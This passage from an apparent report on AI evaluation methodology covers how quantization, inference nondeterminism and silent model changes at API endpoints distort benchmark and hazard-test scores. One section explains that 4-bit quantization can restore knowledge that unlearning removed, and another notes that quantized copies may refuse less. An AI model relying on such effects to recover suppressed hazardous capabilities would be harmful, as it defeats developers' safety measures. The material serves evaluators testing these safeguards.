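The 3-bit GSQ-RCO copy scored 96.9% on AIME, against 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. Testing it only on competition mathematics would have missed this loss. *QUASAR* (2026) offers a likely explanation in the rounding errors that can build up over the long contexts in which agents and reasoning models work. The median DeepSWE context is 92,000 tokens, but the benchmark can't separate the effect of a long context from that of taking many steps.

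Kim's method avoided the loss at 3 bits by calibrating on text that the original model had written during agent sessions. These results need some caution because Kim both developed and tested the method, with one attempt per task, while Unsloth used a different harness and at least three passes. A lead of two or three tasks over the original is noise. Still, the results suggest that 3-bit weights can preserve long-task ability, and that the older 3-bit copies lost it because of how they were made.

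A quantized copy can also be good at one subject and poor at another. An early 2-bit version that Kim tuned only on coding sessions scored 77.3% on AIME, a math exam, and adding general text raised the score to 86.0%. Hardly anyone is likely to calibrate a model on virology, so a good coding score is weak evidence that a copy has kept its knowledge of viruses.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four coding models that could run their own programs and revise them. It found no statistically significant loss of accuracy on 115 competition problems over three runs. However, the largest drop was from 13.9% to 10.7%, nearly a quarter of what that model could solve, so the study can't rule out a meaningful loss.

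The way the models solved problems changed more clearly. Over the three runs, the smallest model solved 17 problems without running code and 10 after running it. Its 4-bit AWQ version solved none without running code and 25 after running it. The totals, 27 and 25, are almost equal, but the 4-bit version might have done much worse in a test without a tool for running code.

### Longer reasoning and token limits

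Quantized reasoning models tend to write more before they answer. In Lian and colleagues' tests, most 4-bit versions of the two Qwen3 models wrote 4% to 14% more reasoning on average, while versions made by plain rounding wrote about 43% more. At 3 bits, the increase ranged from 19% to 292%.

Lotfi and colleagues found that a 3-bit AWQ version of their 1.5-billion-weight model wrote much longer answers on MATH-500, averaging 23,400 tokens against the original's 5,200, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. To find where the extra text came from, they compared the two versions' token probabilities after the same preceding text. The probabilities differed least on mathematical symbols and most where the original was already uncertain. The affected tokens included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning.

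In 139 of the 3-bit version's 265 wrong answers, the model had reached the correct solution and then abandoned it. The original had done this 19 times. If the 3-bit version had kept those 139 solutions, it would have scored 74.8%. Lotfi and colleagues also made such words less likely during generation, which raised accuracy by up to 14.2 points without changing the weights. Part of the loss therefore came from failing to stop at a correct solution, and a user who knows this can recover some of the lost ability.

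If a quantized model reasons at greater length than the original, a token limit can lower its score. Suppose the original needs 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000 tokens to solve five problems. With a limit of 32,000, it solves all five. A quantized copy that needs 30% more tokens would need 32,500 and 39,000 for the last two, so the engine would cut off both answers and the score would drop from 100% to 60%. A time limit on an agent task can have the same effect. On one benchmark, Lian and colleagues' 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the original took 285, even though 4-bit weights let the chip produce tokens faster.

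Raising the token limit helps only if the model eventually finishes. Alimaskina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on GPQA Diamond with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The 16-bit version improved as the limit rose. The 2-bit version wrote much more but improved very little, because it often got stuck in loops or kept checking an answer it had already found. A comparison at the shortest limit would have understated the accuracy lost at 2-bit precision, since that limit also lowered the 16-bit version's score.

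An evaluator can check whether the limit on answer length is lowering a model's score by counting the answers that reached it and rerunning those with a higher limit. If the model then finishes and answers correctly, the original limit was lowering the score. If it repeats itself until it reaches the new limit, using a higher-precision copy of the model is the better remedy.

### Equal averages and changed answers

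A quantized copy of a model can have the same average accuracy as the original and still get different questions right. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues compared six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

The gains nearly match the losses, even though a random change to a multiple-choice answer is more likely to spoil a right one than to repair a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues found that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so rounding errors change wrong answers more easily. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the original's right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the original had 600 right out of 1,000, the 4-bit version would lose 30 of them and change 53 of the wrong answers. If 40% of those 53 became right, it would gain 21. The score would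 fall by only 0.9 points, although 51 questions had switched between right and wrong.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons of models with their compressed versions. The typical share of questions that switched was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had exactly equal accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those.

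Switched answers don't matter to a verdict that depends only on an average, provided the average really is unchanged. Showing that takes more questions than most tests have. If a share *d* of questions switches and the evaluator wants to confirm that the two averages are within a margin *m*, Singh's formula comes to roughly:

n = 6.2 × d / m²

This gives an 80% chance of confirming equality when the true averages are the same. If 12% of questions switch, the median in Singh's data, an evaluator needs about 1,855 questions for a margin of 2 points. Only about 4.8% of GPQA questions switch, but the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are still only enough for a margin of about 4 points.

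Switches matter more when a threshold depends on particular items. Anthropic's DNA synthesis test requires success on all ten pathogens, so one switched item can decide whether a model passes.

### Knowledge that returned after quantization

Quantization usually leaves a model's abilities unchanged or weaker. The main exception involves unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The material to be removed was news articles and Harry Potter books, so the study doesn't show that dangerous knowledge would return to the same extent.

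Rounding causes this. Unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities tend to change each weight only slightly, and *QUAIL* (2026) explains that rounding can erase a change smaller than the gap between two storable values. If unlearning moved the weight of 0.33 in the earlier example to 0.31, both values would round to 0.3. When this happens to enough weights, quantizing the model after unlearning gives a result close to quantizing it before.

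Several groups have since designed unlearning methods to survive quantization. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) both report that forgetting largely holds at 4 bits, again in tests on news articles and books. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) changes the model's activations while it runs instead of its weights, so there are no weight changes for rounding to undo. That approach suits a hosted product, but someone who downloads the weights would also get the knowledge that the method suppresses.

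The original finding therefore applies to particular unlearning methods. But a developer who relies on unlearning to keep an open-weight model below a threshold needs to test the 4-bit copies people will make as well as the released file, because ruling out a capability at full precision doesn't rule it out in the quantized versions.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

No published study seems to rerun biology, chemistry or cyber capability tests on an ordinary model at several precisions, although a limited search could have missed one. The nearest evidence comes from two unlearning papers that use WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) found that its unlearned models' WMDP scores were comparable at 16, 8 and 4 bits. *RA²* (2026) reports 29.3% on the biology questions and 27.3% on the cyber questions before quantization, and similar scores at 8 and 4 bits.

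Guessing gives about 25% on WMDP, and the *RA²* model already scored close to that, so quantization could hardly lower its score. These results are useful evidence that the hazardous knowledge did not come back, but they can't show how much 4-bit quantization would lower the score of a model that still has the knowledge, which an evaluator testing a quantized endpoint needs to know.

Quantization can also change how often a model refuses. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) studied three small chat models and found that the number of bits did not predict whether refusals would change. In earlier work it cites, some low-bit models refused less and others refused more. A quantized copy might therefore score higher than the original on a hazard test only because it refuses fewer questions.

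Without direct measurements of how precision affects the results, the safest way to judge an open-weight model is to run the hazard test at the precision the developer released. If the only available endpoint uses a lower precision, the long agent tasks are the first to rerun on rented chips, because ordinary benchmarks suggest that lower precision reduces performance most on those tasks.

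## Measuring variation between identical runs

The same test can give different results on two runs, even with the same endpoint, engine and precision. Random sampling explains part of this, but results can still differ at temperature 0 because the raw token scores the engine calculates can vary slightly between runs.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), explains the consequences with a format that keeps three digits. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,253.4, which the format rounds to 1,250. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, but the same thing happens with more extreme numbers:

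(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a number that large. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab also added one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Each raw score depends on many sums of thousands of products. Engines usually store the intermediate results in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding can affect the score at many points.

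Thinking Machines Lab argues that parallel threads, which engineers often blamed, do not cause the changing order of additions in language models. A graphics chip runs thousands of threads at once, and if each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which finishes first. But the code that runs language models typically has no such shared totals. When several cores split a sum, they combine the parts in a fixed order. To demonstrate this, the lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a chip and got identical bits every time.

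*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that identical reruns on Nvidia's GH200 chips matched exactly at only 30% of positions. The cause was an attention routine in Nvidia's cuDNN library, and turning it off made the reruns identical.

### From server load to a different answer

Two identical requests can produce different outputs even when the same calculation always gives the same result. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is the number of other requests the server is handling. This number determines the batch size, which affects how the chip splits up its sums.

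*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives a small example. A chip with two cores has to add four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for one request. If that request is alone in the batch, the chip splits the sum to keep both cores busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four requests, each core already has enough work, so one core adds all four numbers in sequence, and the total can differ from the first in its last digits.

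Like batch size, prefix caching changes how the sums are grouped. Suppose an engine handles tokens in blocks of 32. A prompt of 128 tokens fills four blocks, but if 80 of those tokens are already stored, the engine may need three blocks for them and two for the 48 new ones. Agent tests resend a growing conversation at every step, so they are exposed to this effect throughout.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two nearly tied tokens swapping rank between runs. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers diverged from that point.

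Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common near-ties are. They recorded the gap between the two highest raw scores at 2.6 million positions. It was under 0.1 at about 1% of them. Moving a model to a different type of chip typically changed the gap by 0.063. From their figures, the chance that any one token flips is roughly 0.3%. If *p* is that chance and *L* is the length of the answer in tokens, then:

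chance that two answers differ = 1 − (1 − p)^L

This comes to about 45% for a 200-token answer and 95% for a 1,000-token one. Predictions of this kind were typically about 1.5 times the rates Cooper and colleagues observed, so these estimates are probably somewhat high.

After the first differing token, the texts soon diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. The two versions of an answer usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

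In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The lab then replaced the code for the affected operations with batch-invariant versions, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that batching caused the differences. The result provides little information about benchmark scores, though, because both birthplaces are correct and a grader would have accepted either.

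### What mixture-of-experts models may add

In a mixture-of-experts model, near-ties can also arise inside the network, where a component in each layer chooses the experts for every token. When two experts score almost equally, a rounding difference can change the choice. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) found that this made training runs diverge, and that a comparable dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, was far more stable. Training accumulates differences over many updates, so the effect on answers from a finished model may be smaller.

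Some designs also limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Vosti* that this can make one customer's answer depend on another customer's tokens as well as on rounding.

It is hard to predict from a model's design how much any of this will affect it. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested another possible source of noise, which is that engines choose settings for the expert calculations in mixture-of-experts models according to how many tokens are in the batch. All 18 settings it compared for Qwen3-30B-A3B gave exactly the same bits as the setting in SGLang's deterministic mode. The model in the Feynman experiment was also a mixture-of-experts model, and batch-invariant code made it fully repeatable.

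### Scores on twelve hardware set-ups

Yuan and colleagues measured how this noise affects benchmark scores (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, NeurIPS). They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature 0, using 12 combinations of chip type (Nvidia's A100 or L40S), number of chips (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence from the paper as an example of the thread-order explanation, but the measurements hold whichever explanation is right.

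The paper's summary reports up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in answer length. The detailed results show that these figures are standard deviations, so the extremes were further apart. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on AIME 2024, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups. With that standard deviation, the highest and lowest of the 12 scores must be at least 17.5 points apart, which on a 30-question test means a gap of at least six questions, or 20 points. The length of the model's answer to the same question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied much less, with standard deviations below 2 points for accuracy and about 200 tokens or less for length.

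More precise arithmetic removed nearly all the variation. The table shows the Qwen model's scores on the six set-ups with A100 chips, and its average scores when Yuan and colleagues sampled from it at a temperature of 0.7.

| Test and arithmetic | One greedy run | Average of sampled runs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, bfloat16 | 36.7% to 53.3% | 54.2% to 55.2% (64 runs) |
| AIME 2024, 32-bit | 43.3% on all six | 53.4% to 55.6% (64 runs) |
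| MATH-500, bfloat16 | 85.4% to 88.6% | 90.4% to 91.2% (4 runs) |
| MATH-500, 32-bit | 86.6% to 87.0% | 90.6% to 90.9% (4 runs) |

Changing the number of chips or the batch size could have moved this model's score across a 50% threshold on AIME. Averaging 64 sampled runs reduced the range of scores from 16.6 points to 1.

The number of questions matters as much as the number of runs. If *p(i)* is the chance that the model gets question *i* right in a single run and *n* is the number of questions, then:

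standard deviation of one run = √(Σ p(i) × (1 − p(i))) / n

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add no variation between runs. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right on half the test, and its results on the rest never change. Scores then have a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points on a 30-question test and 1.6 points on a 500-question test. Averaging 16 runs of the 30-question test also reduces the standard deviation to 1.6 points, and averaging 64 runs reduces it to 0.8.

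Those last two figures are close to what Yuan and colleagues found. For the two reasoning models in bfloat16, averages of 16 runs varied between set-ups by 1.7 and 1.5 points, and averages of 64 runs by 0.4 and 0.9. They attribute most of this spread to limited precision. But ordinary sampling would produce about as much spread, and over 64 runs the Qwen model's 32-bit scores varied more than its bfloat16 scores. There is little sign that any of the six set-ups was consistently better than the others.

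With greedy decoding, scores on large tests are fairly steady between runs. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server, the model's answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions. Even if all 33 had switched between right and wrong, with equal chances each way, the score would typically change by less than half a percentage point.

An average score can also hide such changes, as it can with quantized models. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, tested diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several steps instead of writing it token by token. On one benchmark, changing the GPUs left the average score almost unchanged, but in 0.6% of the question-by-question comparisons, one answer was right and the other wrong.

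On a shared endpoint, where the evaluator doesn't control the batches, numerical noise changes with the load and appears as scatter between identical runs. On an evaluator's own chips with fixed batches, the noise acts as a serving shift instead, because a greedy run may score several points differently on another type of chip.

### What repeatable inference costs

Batch-invariant code is slower because it has to use one method for every batch size, even where another would be faster. Both major engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a mode that uses it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's deterministic mode, which builds on Thinking Machines Lab's code.

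Researchers spent much of 2026 trying to make runs repeatable with less loss of speed. Gond and colleagues let the engine generate text in the usual fast way, then check it in short stretches using a calculation of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the engine goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of their requests needed no correction. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then fill every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries so that the chip always divides its sums in the same way. Xin and colleagues keep the fast code and hold constant only the choices that depend on the batch.

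| Method | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant code | Default vLLM, 1,000 short answers | 42 to 55 seconds, against 26 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, as measured by Gond and colleagues | Default SGLang, 11 requests at once | 415 tokens per second, against 931 |
| Zhao and colleagues' fixed-size batches | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 15% to 324% more output per second |
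| Xin and colleagues' fixed choices | Default vLLM and SGLang | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token |

The engines' own deterministic modes took up to 10.3 times as long by the last of these measures. However, Xin and colleagues had tuned their method to each workload, and it could take about four times as long with settings tuned for a different one. Fixed-size batches only help when there are many requests to fill them, so they suit a large benchmark better than an agent working alone. Some developers now build repeatability in from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* describes batch-invariant code for the whole model and reports that it adds negligible overhead when generating text.

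An evaluator shouldn't assume a deterministic mode works for every model. Qin and colleagues tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing raw scores under different batch sizes, prompt splits and stored prefixes. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in all 784 comparisons, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test. A mismatch in raw scores often leaves the answer unchanged, but it means the mode can't guarantee identical answers. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, with a machine-checked proof, that passed every comparison on seven models. It runs on only one chip and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

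**Agreement across chip types** is harder to achieve, because each generation of chips multiplies and rounds differently. Cooper and colleagues ran three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on A100, L40S and H100 chips at temperature 0. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the answer text differed between at least two of the chips on 31% to 100% of problems. The simplest remedy is to calculate in 32 bits, which, according to Yuan and colleagues, doubles memory use and running time. Their method, LayerCast, uses about a third less memory than that because it stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation.

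LayerCast reduced the differences in Cooper and colleagues' tests to at most 0.51% of problems. It could not guarantee zero, because cutting rounding noise tenfold makes flips about ten times rarer but does not rule them out. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of addition in the model's largest calculations. Their version gave identical text on all three chips in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, differed on one problem in the twelfth, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

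Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, Karim (2026) converted a small Qwen model to integers and got bit-for-bit identical results on two processor families. Karim showed agreement between a CPU and a GPU for only one matrix multiplication, and doesn't claim that the method is faster.

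### Why repeated sampling is usually better

A deterministic engine gives repeatable results, but those results can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returned zero for every raw score would be perfectly deterministic. A faulty chat template would also affect every run of a deterministic engine in the same way.

Even without a fault, one greedy run records only one of the answers the model might give to each question. In Yuan and colleagues' AIME test, the model scored 43.3% on all six set-ups with greedy decoding in 32-bit arithmetic, but averaged about 54% when it sampled. Its greedy runs on MATH-500 also scored about 4 points lower than its sampled runs. This is only one model, and others may score no lower at temperature 0. But an evaluator with a 50% threshold on AIME would have concluded from every 32-bit greedy run that this model was below the threshold,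 even though its sampled average was above it.

Sampled runs also show what an attacker could achieve through repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight. A greedy run will probably fail, but someone who can try 20 times and recognise a correct solution has a 93% chance of getting one.

Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend doing several sampled runs and reporting the average score, the average answer length and error bars. If an evaluator can do only one greedy run, they suggest using 32-bit arithmetic. Deterministic engines are still valuable for finding faults, because if an engineer changes one setting and nothing else can vary, any difference in the answers must come from that setting.

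### A procedure for repeated runs

The following steps estimate run-to-run variation on one endpoint.

1. **Fix the inputs.** Use the developer's recommended sampling settings, keep to one provider, and save the exact text sent to the model. Cooper and colleagues found that the chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their runs extended over two days, up to 37.6% of problems appeared to differ between chips for that reason alone.
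2. **Repeat the whole test.** Give each run a new random seed, because a deterministic engine with the same seed would only produce copies. Spread the runs over quiet and busy hours so that they cover different loads.
3. **Record every question in every run.** Keep outages and cut-off replies separate from wrong answers.
4. **Estimate the variation from the questions.** With *k* runs of *n* questions, and *f(i)* as the share of runs in which the model got question *i* right:

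   standard deviation of one run = √( k / (k − 1) × Σ f(i) × (1 − f(i)) ) / n

5. **Work out how many runs are needed.** The standard error, which is the typical random error of the average, is the standard deviation of one run divided by √k.

Suppose an evaluator runs a 50-question test five times. The model gets 20 questions right every time, 15 wrong every time, and the other 15 right in three runs out of five, so its average score is 58%. Each of the 15 questions with mixed results adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the variance in the number of correct answers, for a total of 3.6. The standard deviation of one run's score is √(1.25 × 3.6) / 50, or 4.2 percentage points, where 1.25 corrects for estimating the variance from only five runs. The standard error of the five-run average is 1.9 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 18 runs in total. More runs would not reduce the separate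 error that comes from having only 50 questions.

The evaluator should also calculate the standard deviation directly from the five overall scores. With so few runs, this second estimate is uncertain by about a third, but it can reveal problems that the question-by-question formula misses because that formula assumes each answer varies independently. If the five runs scored 68%, 66%, 64%, 46% and 46%, their average would still be 58%, but their standard deviation would be 11 points instead of 4.2. Chance would very rarely produce such a difference. Something probably changed at the endpoint after the third run, and the evaluator should find out what before averaging the scores.

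## Detecting a different or changed model behind an API

Developers' incident reports show that it can be hard to find out what changed at an endpoint, even for a company that can inspect its own servers.

### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is Anthropic's account of three faults that overlapped in the systems that serve Claude in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) points out that engineers therefore have to check every infrastructure change on all three.

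The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing system started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window that the company had not yet launched. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server as the original request. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

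The second bug began on 25 August with a faulty setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs. Before an engine draws the next token, it usually discards the least likely candidates, so it first has to find the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. Some steps ran at 16 bits and others at 32, and they could rank different tokens highest. Sometimes the most likely token was missing from the list. If that token had a probability of 90%, the engine had to choose among tokens that should have had a combined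 probability of only 10%.

A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the compiler fault. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then appeared intermittently, depending on which calculations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

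Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first bug began. User complaints had jumped on 29 August, but the company's engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two bugs on 9 September but did not list Claude Opus 3 as affected until 12 September. An evaluator who relied on the first notice would have treated recent Opus 3 results as sound.

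Anthropic was running evaluations throughout, but in a passage Willison quotes, the company admits that these evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms.

Average scores also change little when a fault affects only a small share of requests. Suppose a misrouted question is 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. With 16% of requests misrouted, as at the peak, the average score would fall by 3.2 points. With 0.8% misrouted, it would fall by 0.16 points, far too little to distinguish from ordinary run-to-run variation, even though a 200-question test would have about an 80% chance of including at least one misrouted request.

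Comparing Anthropic's API with other platforms might have worked better. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs did not affect those platforms. An evaluator who sent the same questions to Anthropic's API and to Bedrock on 31 August would have compared a badly affected service with an almost unaffected one.

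Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and committed to running them continuously on its production systems. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one. This fix can itself slightly alter the model's behaviour, because it can change which unlikely tokens remain in the list.

### Incidents in 2026

Users complained to Anthropic again in early 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. These changes did not affect the API or the weights.

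- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software do this on every later turn instead of once, so Claude lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
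- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The second bug appeared only after a session had sat idle for over an hour, which would rarely happen in an automated test. Two unrelated internal changes also hid it from most of the staff looking for it. Anthropic had tested the length instruction for several weeks before adding it and found no loss. Later, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

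An evaluator using Claude Code would have tested a product that changed three times in six weeks, while one testing through the API in March would have seen none of those changes. Only the API results would support conclusions about the model's weights.

Some faults appear only on a busy server. In 2026, users of GLM-5 reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters in long coding sessions. Its developer, Zhipu AI, could not reproduce the problem in a standard set-up. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's report, the team reproduced it in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests by imitating the live service and raising the load. The main cause was that the engine sometimes reused memory in the attention cache before it had finished writing the previous contents.

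At 4 faults per 10,000 requests, an agent task with 150 tool calls would have about a 6% chance of at least one fault. A test of 200 separate questions would probably have none, so passing a quick check with short questions is weak evidence that an endpoint is fit for long agent tasks.

Zhipu found a warning sign in speculative decoding, in which a fast helper proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The main model accepted unusually few proposals when the cache was corrupt and unusually many when the model was repeating itself. Zhipu now stops an answer when the acceptance rate is unusually low or high. Normally, only the company running the servers can see these rates.

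Outsiders get much less information about other incidents. In May 2026, the head of OpenAI's Codex coding agent confirmed two faults that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance from GPT-5.5 in Codex. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* notes that OpenAI published no formal account of them. An evaluator who had used Codex that week could not have told from the announcement which results to discard.

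### When another model answers

Developers also switch models deliberately. For example, Anthropic's filters send some Claude Fable 5 requests to a weaker model. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, but the share could be much higher in a test of hacking or virology. After Anthropic revised those safeguards, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5.

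For Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's filters check the evaluator's prompts as well as files, web search results and anything else the model reads. A flagged cybersecurity request may go to Opus 4.8, so an agent could begin a hacking task on one model and continue on another because of a file it opened halfway through.

A harness can detect these switches if it checks for them. According to Anthropic, a blocked API request returns status code 200, which normally means success, with "refusal" as the stop reason. A harness that checks only the status code would pass the reply to the grader, which would mark it as a wrong answer. If the customer has set up an automatic fallback, the grader instead receives a real answer from a different model. OpenAI has used a similar system in Codex. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), it rerouted suspicious cyber requests from GPT-5.3-Codex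 to the less capable GPT-5.2 and notified the user.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that gave no notice when it acted on requests about developing frontier language models. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the safeguard made the answers worse and that the API returned no sign of this that a customer could log. Anthropic had changed course by 11 June, after criticism. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces its announcement that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested Fable 5's ability to do AI research in those first days may have underestimated it, and their logs would not have shown why.

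### New weights under a familiar name

The largest changes come from new weights. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 Pro model in April 2026 and the official version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, on 13 August. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) reproduces scores for both.

| Test | Preview | August release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known software vulnerabilities) | 52.7 | 83.3 | +30.6 |
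| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 12.8 | 62.7 | +49.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 72.1 | 87.9 | +15.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 37.7 | 42.7 | +5.0 |

On CyberGym, the DeepSeek V4 Pro preview scored 25.6 points below Claude Opus 4.8, and the August release scored 5 points above it. If a score below 60 had been required to rule out a cyber capability, the preview would have qualified and the August release would have missed by a wide margin. Readers can't tell which version was tested if a report lists only "DeepSeek V4 Pro". The smaller V4 Flash improved even more, from 38.7 in its preview to 76.7 in its July release.

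New weights may not account for all of the gain. DeepSeek ran the August release in its own harness at maximum reasoning effort, and does not say in the model card whether the preview's scores came from the same set-up. Still, a different harness alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 12.8 to 62.7 on DeepSWE.

These two versions had different labels. DeepSeek's switch from V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash in September was easier to miss, because the old name kept working and an evaluator's script would have kept running without an error.

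### What version names and fingerprints promise

An alias, such as a family name without a date, is a name that a developer can point to a newer version at any time. It suits customers who want the latest model but is a poor choice for a test that someone may need to repeat. A dated name normally refers to one fixed set of weights. The "0813" in a DeepSeek model name, for example, is the release date.

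A dated model name does not guarantee that the model is served without faults. Anthropic's policy is not to change the model behind an existing name, but the bugs of 2025 affected models whose names had stayed the same. Anthropic had not intended these changes and could not announce them before it knew about them. For open-weight models, the name is an even weaker guarantee because it does not specify how each provider serves the weights.

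Some APIs, including OpenAI's chat interface, return a system fingerprint with each reply, which is a short code for the configuration of the server software. If the code changes between two runs, the evaluator knows that the provider changed something and can keep the results separate. The code does not show what changed or whether it affected the answers. A matching code does not guarantee that the model was served the same way, because the provider decides which changes produce a new code. For example, a compiler fault that appears only at certain batch sizes may not change the code.

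Model names and fingerprints are easy to record, but they depend on what the provider knows and chooses to report. To detect any other changes, the evaluator has to test the model's replies.

### Conformance suites

A conformance suite is a set of requests that a developer publishes so that others can check whether they are serving its model correctly. Moonshot AI's K2 Vendor Verifier, whose counts of malformed tool calls appeared earlier, compares each provider with Moonshot's own API by measuring how often the provider's tool calls follow the required format and whether the model decides to call a tool for the same requests.

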